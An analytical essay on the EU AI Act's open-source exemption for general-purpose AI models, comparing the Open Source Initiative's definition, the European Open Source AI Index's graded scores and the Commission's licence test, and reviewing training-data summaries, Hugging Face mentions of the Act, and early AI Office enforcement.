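Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worked from a February 2024 draft of the Act, in which Article 53 was still Article 52c. They write that open-source developers would escape the technical documentation and "instead" face a vaguer duty to publish a training-data summary. Under the Act as adopted, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish that summary, including those that must also supply the documentation. An exempt developer still has two of the four duties in Article 53(1), the summary and the copyright policy. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also list conformity assessments and human oversight among the burdens on providers of general-purpose models, but the Act imposes those requirements on high-risk systems.

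They also overstate what the public would lose. They describe the exemption as an escape from scientific scrutiny, but scientists would not have seen the technical file anyway. The legal reward for open-washing is therefore smaller than the paper suggests. It is also unlikely to be the main motive, since Meta was already calling Llama 2 open source in July 2023, a year before the Act became law. The licence is still a poor measure of openness, though.

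The index's description of its purpose is also out of date. It still says that the Act does not specify how licences relate to openness and that a future AI Office will have to work this out, but the Commission did much of that work in its July 2025 guidelines.

Blankvoort (2025), in a guide on the index's website, errs in the opposite direction. Blankvoort denies that the Act has a specific exception for open-source models and says that their developers must still disclose the architecture, the weights and the "training procedures". Article 53(2) requires usage information, not training procedures, and details of the training process belong to the technical documentation that the exemption waives. If Blankvoort were right, the index's founders would have much less to criticize, because a developer that published only weights would already have to explain how it had trained the model.

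## Where the positions part: training data, yes-or-no definitions and checking

The Open Source Initiative agrees with the index's founders that publishing weights alone does not make a model open source. Its Open Source AI Definition, adopted in October 2024, also requires the code used to train and run the system and detailed information about the training data. But a developer can meet the definition without releasing all the data, and the index's founders think this leaves too much room for open-washing.

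### Whether developers must release their training data

Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI* explains that the Initiative asks for enough information for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system with the same or similar data. In the forum discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, Jordan Maris, who works on EU policy for the Initiative, described this as a series of fallbacks. Developers should release the data. If they can't, they should say where others can get it and publish the code that sorts and prepares it. Failing that, they should describe the data well enough for others to reproduce the dataset.

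Maris, who used to work for the EU and takes credit for creating the Act's open-source exemption, says lawmakers kept raising the same problems with a duty to release everything. Training data may contain personal information, and an artistic work may carry different licences in different countries. A developer may also discover after release that one image among millions is under copyright and cannot be redistributed. If open-source status depended on sharing every item, every model trained on that dataset would become proprietary, and its provider would have to produce the documents that the Act had excused.

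Something close to this happened to Pythia, a set of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on a public dataset called the Pile and documented unusually well. The Pile's host stopped distributing it after a copyright complaint. Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, raised the case in a 2024 forum thread, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, and asked what Pythia was now. Under a strict data requirement, it would have stopped being open source even though its developers had changed nothing. Another participant replied that losing necessary source code is a serious problem for any project, AI or not. That is true, but ordinary software projects rarely depend on millions of works by people outside the project.

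Julia Ferraioli, who started the thread, wanted developers to release the data so that others could retrain the model and get statistically similar results. Maffulli doubted that anyone would. Retraining is expensive and does not produce an identical model, and most people adapt the weights they already have. Dingemanse pointed to RedPajama, an attempt to replicate Meta's Llama, but Maffulli answered that its makers wanted a new model with a more permissive licence and were not checking the old one.

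Dingemanse's better argument was that open training data can be audited, which takes far less computing power than retraining a model. What's In My Big Data? searched several open datasets and found questions from well-known tests in them, so models trained on that data may score higher partly because they have seen the questions. A description of the data would have revealed this only if the developer already knew and chose to mention it.

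The index has not always applied the stricter rule. Maffulli noticed that it gave Pythia-Chat-Base-7B full marks for data, although the model's developers shared their fine-tuning data as Google Drive links and nobody could confirm which version they had used. Dingemanse conceded the point and said the team was too small to grade disclosure, availability and licensing separately.

Dingemanse's main worry is that companies could use the Initiative's definition in bad faith. It allows for data that others can obtain only for a fee and for data that is private, and a company could put most of its dataset in those categories. Maris had already said in 2025 that no system known to meet the definition had withheld its data. That is only partly reassuring, because the few systems that met it came largely from research projects that wanted to share. Companies would have more reason to test the definition's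 limits if legal relief depended on it. Much would then depend on who decides that data cannot be shared, and neither the Initiative nor the index has a regulator's power to demand proof.

### What the official summary adds

The AI Office's template for the compulsory training-data summary might have settled part of this dispute. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". While drafting the template, the AI Office (2025) reminded stakeholders that Recital 107 of the Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed and that takes account of trade secrets.

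Providers of general-purpose AI models must list their main data collections in a summary of their training data, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). They must also name the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. They give the size of the data in broad ranges and describe in general terms how they processed it. The summary covers all stages of training, from the base model to later tuning.

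The think tank Open Future had worked with the Mozilla Foundation on a more demanding blueprint. In its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso objects that the template does not clearly require separate lists for text, images and video, and does not say how to compare their size. If a provider counts bytes, a few video sites could push most text sources off a combined list, while another measure could hide the image sources. Warso also expects providers to answer the questions on processing with boilerplate about "state-of-the-art" filters.

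A novelist could learn from such a summary that a company had scraped a piracy site, if the site was large enough to make the list, but she could not search for her own books. Nor could an engineer rebuild the dataset. The summary therefore falls well short of both the Initiative's definition and what Ferraioli wanted:

| Rule | What a developer must disclose about training data |
|---|---|
| The Act's conditions for the exemption | Nothing |
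| The Act's training-data summary | Main collections, most-scraped domains, approximate sizes, general description of processing |
| The Initiative's definition | Enough detail to build an equivalent system, including where to get obtainable data |
| Ferraioli's proposal | The data itself, in an identifiable version and under an open licence |

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Will Orr (2026) doubts that even good lists of sources would achieve much, arguing that disclosing only a dataset's composition leaves the practices and reasons behind it hidden. But the template does require providers to disclose something, which is an improvement for the many models whose developers disclose nothing.

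Early compliance was uneven. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded the five summaries they could find. Four passed, including those for Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. They found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Five summaries are too few to show how open developers generally behave, and Dick Blankvoort works on the index. But the results show that a small team can produce a good summary, which makes it harder for a large company to argue that the work is too burdensome.

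### One definition or a score

Dingemanse argued on the Initiative's forum in 2024 that openness should be graded because a single definition gives lobbyists a single target. Pamela Chestek, an open-source lawyer, replied that a range of meanings would give companies more ways to mislead people. Maffulli accused the index's founders of making open-washing easier. Companies have long claimed that their software is somewhat open because the open-source label is so valuable, Maffulli wrote, citing Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative of the early 2000s. Maffulli would put a system that narrowly misses the definition in the same category as one that misses it by a wide margin. The Open Source Initiative repeated the argument in a later post, *There are no "Degrees of Open"*, where it compared openness to freedom and said that people either have it or do not.

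History lends some support to the Initiative's position. Its definition of open-source software has survived 26 years of companies trying to stretch the term, whereas fair-trade coffee, the authors' own example, shows what happens when the organisations that maintain a standard agree to weaken it. Dingemanse could answer that the Initiative has already weakened its standard for AI, and later described its AI definition as "watered down" on training data.

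The two sides disagreed less than their language suggested. Dingemanse wrote to Maffulli that "for legislatory and regulatory purposes, we probably need that kind of clarity", and added that the index could easily include a pass-or-fail column. The index also has other uses. For example, a lecturer who wants to show students how a language model works may find BLOOM ideal despite its licence restrictions.

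A legal exemption needs a cutoff in any case, because a provider either owes the documents or does not. With a score, the cutoff creates a problem that the authors' paper does not solve, which is that openness in one respect can make up for secrecy in another. Take a model that is closed on both kinds of training data and on the datasheet, partly open on the preprint and the model card, and open on the other nine features of the 2024 framework. With equal weights it scores

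(9 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 14 = 71%

A model could clear a 50% cutoff comfortably even if its developer disclosed nothing about its training data, which the Index's researchers most want disclosed. To prevent this, legislators could give data more weight or require a minimum score on each essential feature. The second solution is simpler, but it amounts to a yes-or-no definition with several conditions, much like the Open Source Initiative's.

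Somebody would also have to set the weights. The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, but it has no such power over the conditions in Article 53(2), so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act. They could write the weights into the law, where they would soon be out of date, or let the Commission set them, which would invite lobbying at every revision. Adopting the index's criteria would give a small university team power over companies' legal duties. Those criteria have changed since 2024, most notably on licences like BLOOM's, and each change could have moved models in or out of the exemption. Giving the job to the Open Source Initiative would raise a similar objection. According to its *EU AI Act and CRA*, the Commission has already invited the Initiative to help develop codes of practice under the Act, but that is a much smaller role than deciding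 who is exempt.

### The same models under different tests

The choice of test changes the outcome for well-known models. The verdicts below on the Commission's test and the Initiative's definition are unofficial interpretations. The ranks come from the index's August 2026 list of 123 entries.

| Model | Commission's licence test | Initiative's definition | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Passes | Probably passes | 4th |
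| BLOOM | Doubtful, because of banned uses | Fails, because of banned uses | 3rd (as BLOOMZ) |
| Mistral Large 3 | Passes | Fails, because data is undisclosed | 96th |
| Qwen3 | Passes | Fails, because data is undisclosed | 118th (as Qwen) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fails, because of its user threshold | Fails on licence and data | Meta's models ranked low in 2024 |

The tests give the same result for OLMo and Llama but different results for BLOOM, Mistral and Qwen. Dingemanse argued in the forum that BigScience had shared the code and data work behind BLOOM, which would let others with enough computing power train their own version, whereas Mistral had released weights under Apache 2.0 without the code or data work. But Dingemanse accepted that BLOOM should not count as open source by the Initiative's standard. Another participant thought StarCoder2, a model for writing code, was in a similar position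 because its training was open enough but its licence ruled it out.

Which result is better depends on what the exemption is for. If the aim is to help European companies build on free models, the Commission's test makes sense, because a start-up can build a medical product with Qwen3, while BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to give medical advice. The test makes much less sense if the exemption is a reward for transparency. Recital 102 gives both reasons for the exemption.

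The licence test also takes much less work to apply. An official, or a fairly simple program, can compare a licence with a list of acceptable terms and check that the weights, configuration file and model card are there. Grading a model's data disclosure requires an expert to read papers and follow links, and the index's own mistakes show how easy it is to get this wrong.

### What providers say about the Act

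Hugging Face is a natural place to look for claims to the exemption. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) of the University of Passau collected the site's public models, datasets and applications created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine. They searched more than 4.2 million repository cards (the descriptive pages), a million discussions and over 70 million notes on file changes. Two coders then classified the 3,332 matches by hand, agreeing on 96% of them before discussing the rest.

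Many matches had nothing to do with the law, partly because the search term "AIA" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. After the coders removed these matches, 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 change notes remained, so about one card in 3,000 mentions the Act. Most of those cards briefly state that the owner complies or that users are responsible for complying. Only nine claim that the Act, or part of it, does not apply. The reasons that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote concern certification and the definition of a general-purpose model, not the open-source exemption. One owner mistook the guidelines' 10^23 threshold for part of the Act.

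Mojica-Hanke and colleagues make clear that these figures measure mentions of the Act, not compliance with it. A provider can publish a perfect training-data summary without naming the Act. Most of the site's three million models are probably small adaptations or specialised tools whose owners have no obligations under Article 53, so the low share is less striking than it looks.

The researchers suspect that some publishers stay silent because they think the exemption covers them, and that many of these publishers are wrong. They have no direct evidence of what publishers believe, and they mistakenly include information about training among the exemption's conditions. But they cite earlier research that found only 37.8% of the site's models declared a machine-readable licence. A model with no licence at all cannot qualify for the exemption, even if anyone can download it.

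Users themselves rarely point out violations. Fifteen discussions alleged violations, and one user started ten of them. Other users reported that person as spam in three of those discussions.

### Whether companies will reshape their releases

A company could also design a release that qualifies for the exemption but gives others little. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They suggest a company might withhold documentation, restrict access, publish a model that costs too much for most people to run, or leave out the safety filters and watermarking tools that a European business would need.

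The evidence from Yew and colleagues is mostly analogies. In 2001, for instance, Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. Such cases show that companies respond to legal categories, but the researchers acknowledge that they had found little documented avoidance of the AI Act. They also wrote before the Commission's guidelines, which now rule out restrictive licences and many sign-up forms. A company can still publish a model that needs very expensive hardware, because the conditions don't cover the cost of running it.

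Antoine Cerqueira Da Costa thinks such behaviour would go unpunished. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) reports that 97% of Chinese open models carry permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic training data, and treats the gap as a breach of the legal definition of open source. That is a mistake, because the exemption does not depend on data disclosure. The essay is more persuasive on enforcement. A developer with no office, assets or revenue in Europe has little reason to fear a fine. The exemption makes enforcement slightly harder, because it also frees such a developer from appointing a representative whom the AI Office could contact.

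### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office began by asking about duties that the exemption leaves in place. In August 2026 it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had published no training-data summary or had ignored informal questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies. A company that does not answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

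Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, inferred from the requests that the AI Office now expects providers to have drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. That expectation makes sense for an open model only if its provider does not qualify for the exemption. No request or decision testing the exemption appears to have become public by early December 2026. The AI Office may have raised the exemption privately, but its most visible work has been on other matters. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

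That order of priorities is understandable because staff are limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three days later, McNeil (2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Even with the new staff, officials who must watch for cyberattacks and loss of control are unlikely to spend much time checking whether a mid-sized model has the right licence.

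Checks on exemption claims will probably depend on complaints. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool open to any person or organisation, but it covers AI systems and not the models inside them. People who work with a model's provider can use a whistleblower tool, and companies that build on the model have their own channel. None of these channels fits an academic who thinks a provider has wrongly claimed the exemption, though that person can still write to the AI Office. The index's team is in this position, although it has more evidence on open models than most potential complainants.

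### What the exemption is worth

No one seems to have published an estimate of what the waived duties cost. Yew and colleagues cite figures of up to €400,000, or 17% on top of development costs, but these cover compliance with the Act more broadly. Preparing two sets of documents and appointing a representative should cost much less, particularly for a provider that already keeps good records of its training.

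Large companies probably gain least from the exemption. A company that also sells a closed general-purpose model already needs staff and procedures to document that model, and a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. Its most powerful open models may also exceed the systemic-risk threshold, above which the exemption does not apply. This weakens the claim Maris made in *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, a talk at the FOSDEM open-source conference, that the exemption is to blame for a wave of open-washing.

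Some providers may value the exemption more for secrecy than for the money it saves, because the file it waives would contain training details that a company might prefer not to write down for regulators. But the AI Office can still demand information to check whether a provider complies, so the exemption offers little protection against a determined regulator.

The relief matters most to small developers outside the EU, such as a university group with one model and no lawyer, for whom a paid representative could be the largest expense. Such a group may also be the least likely to know that its licence disqualifies it, or that it still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary.
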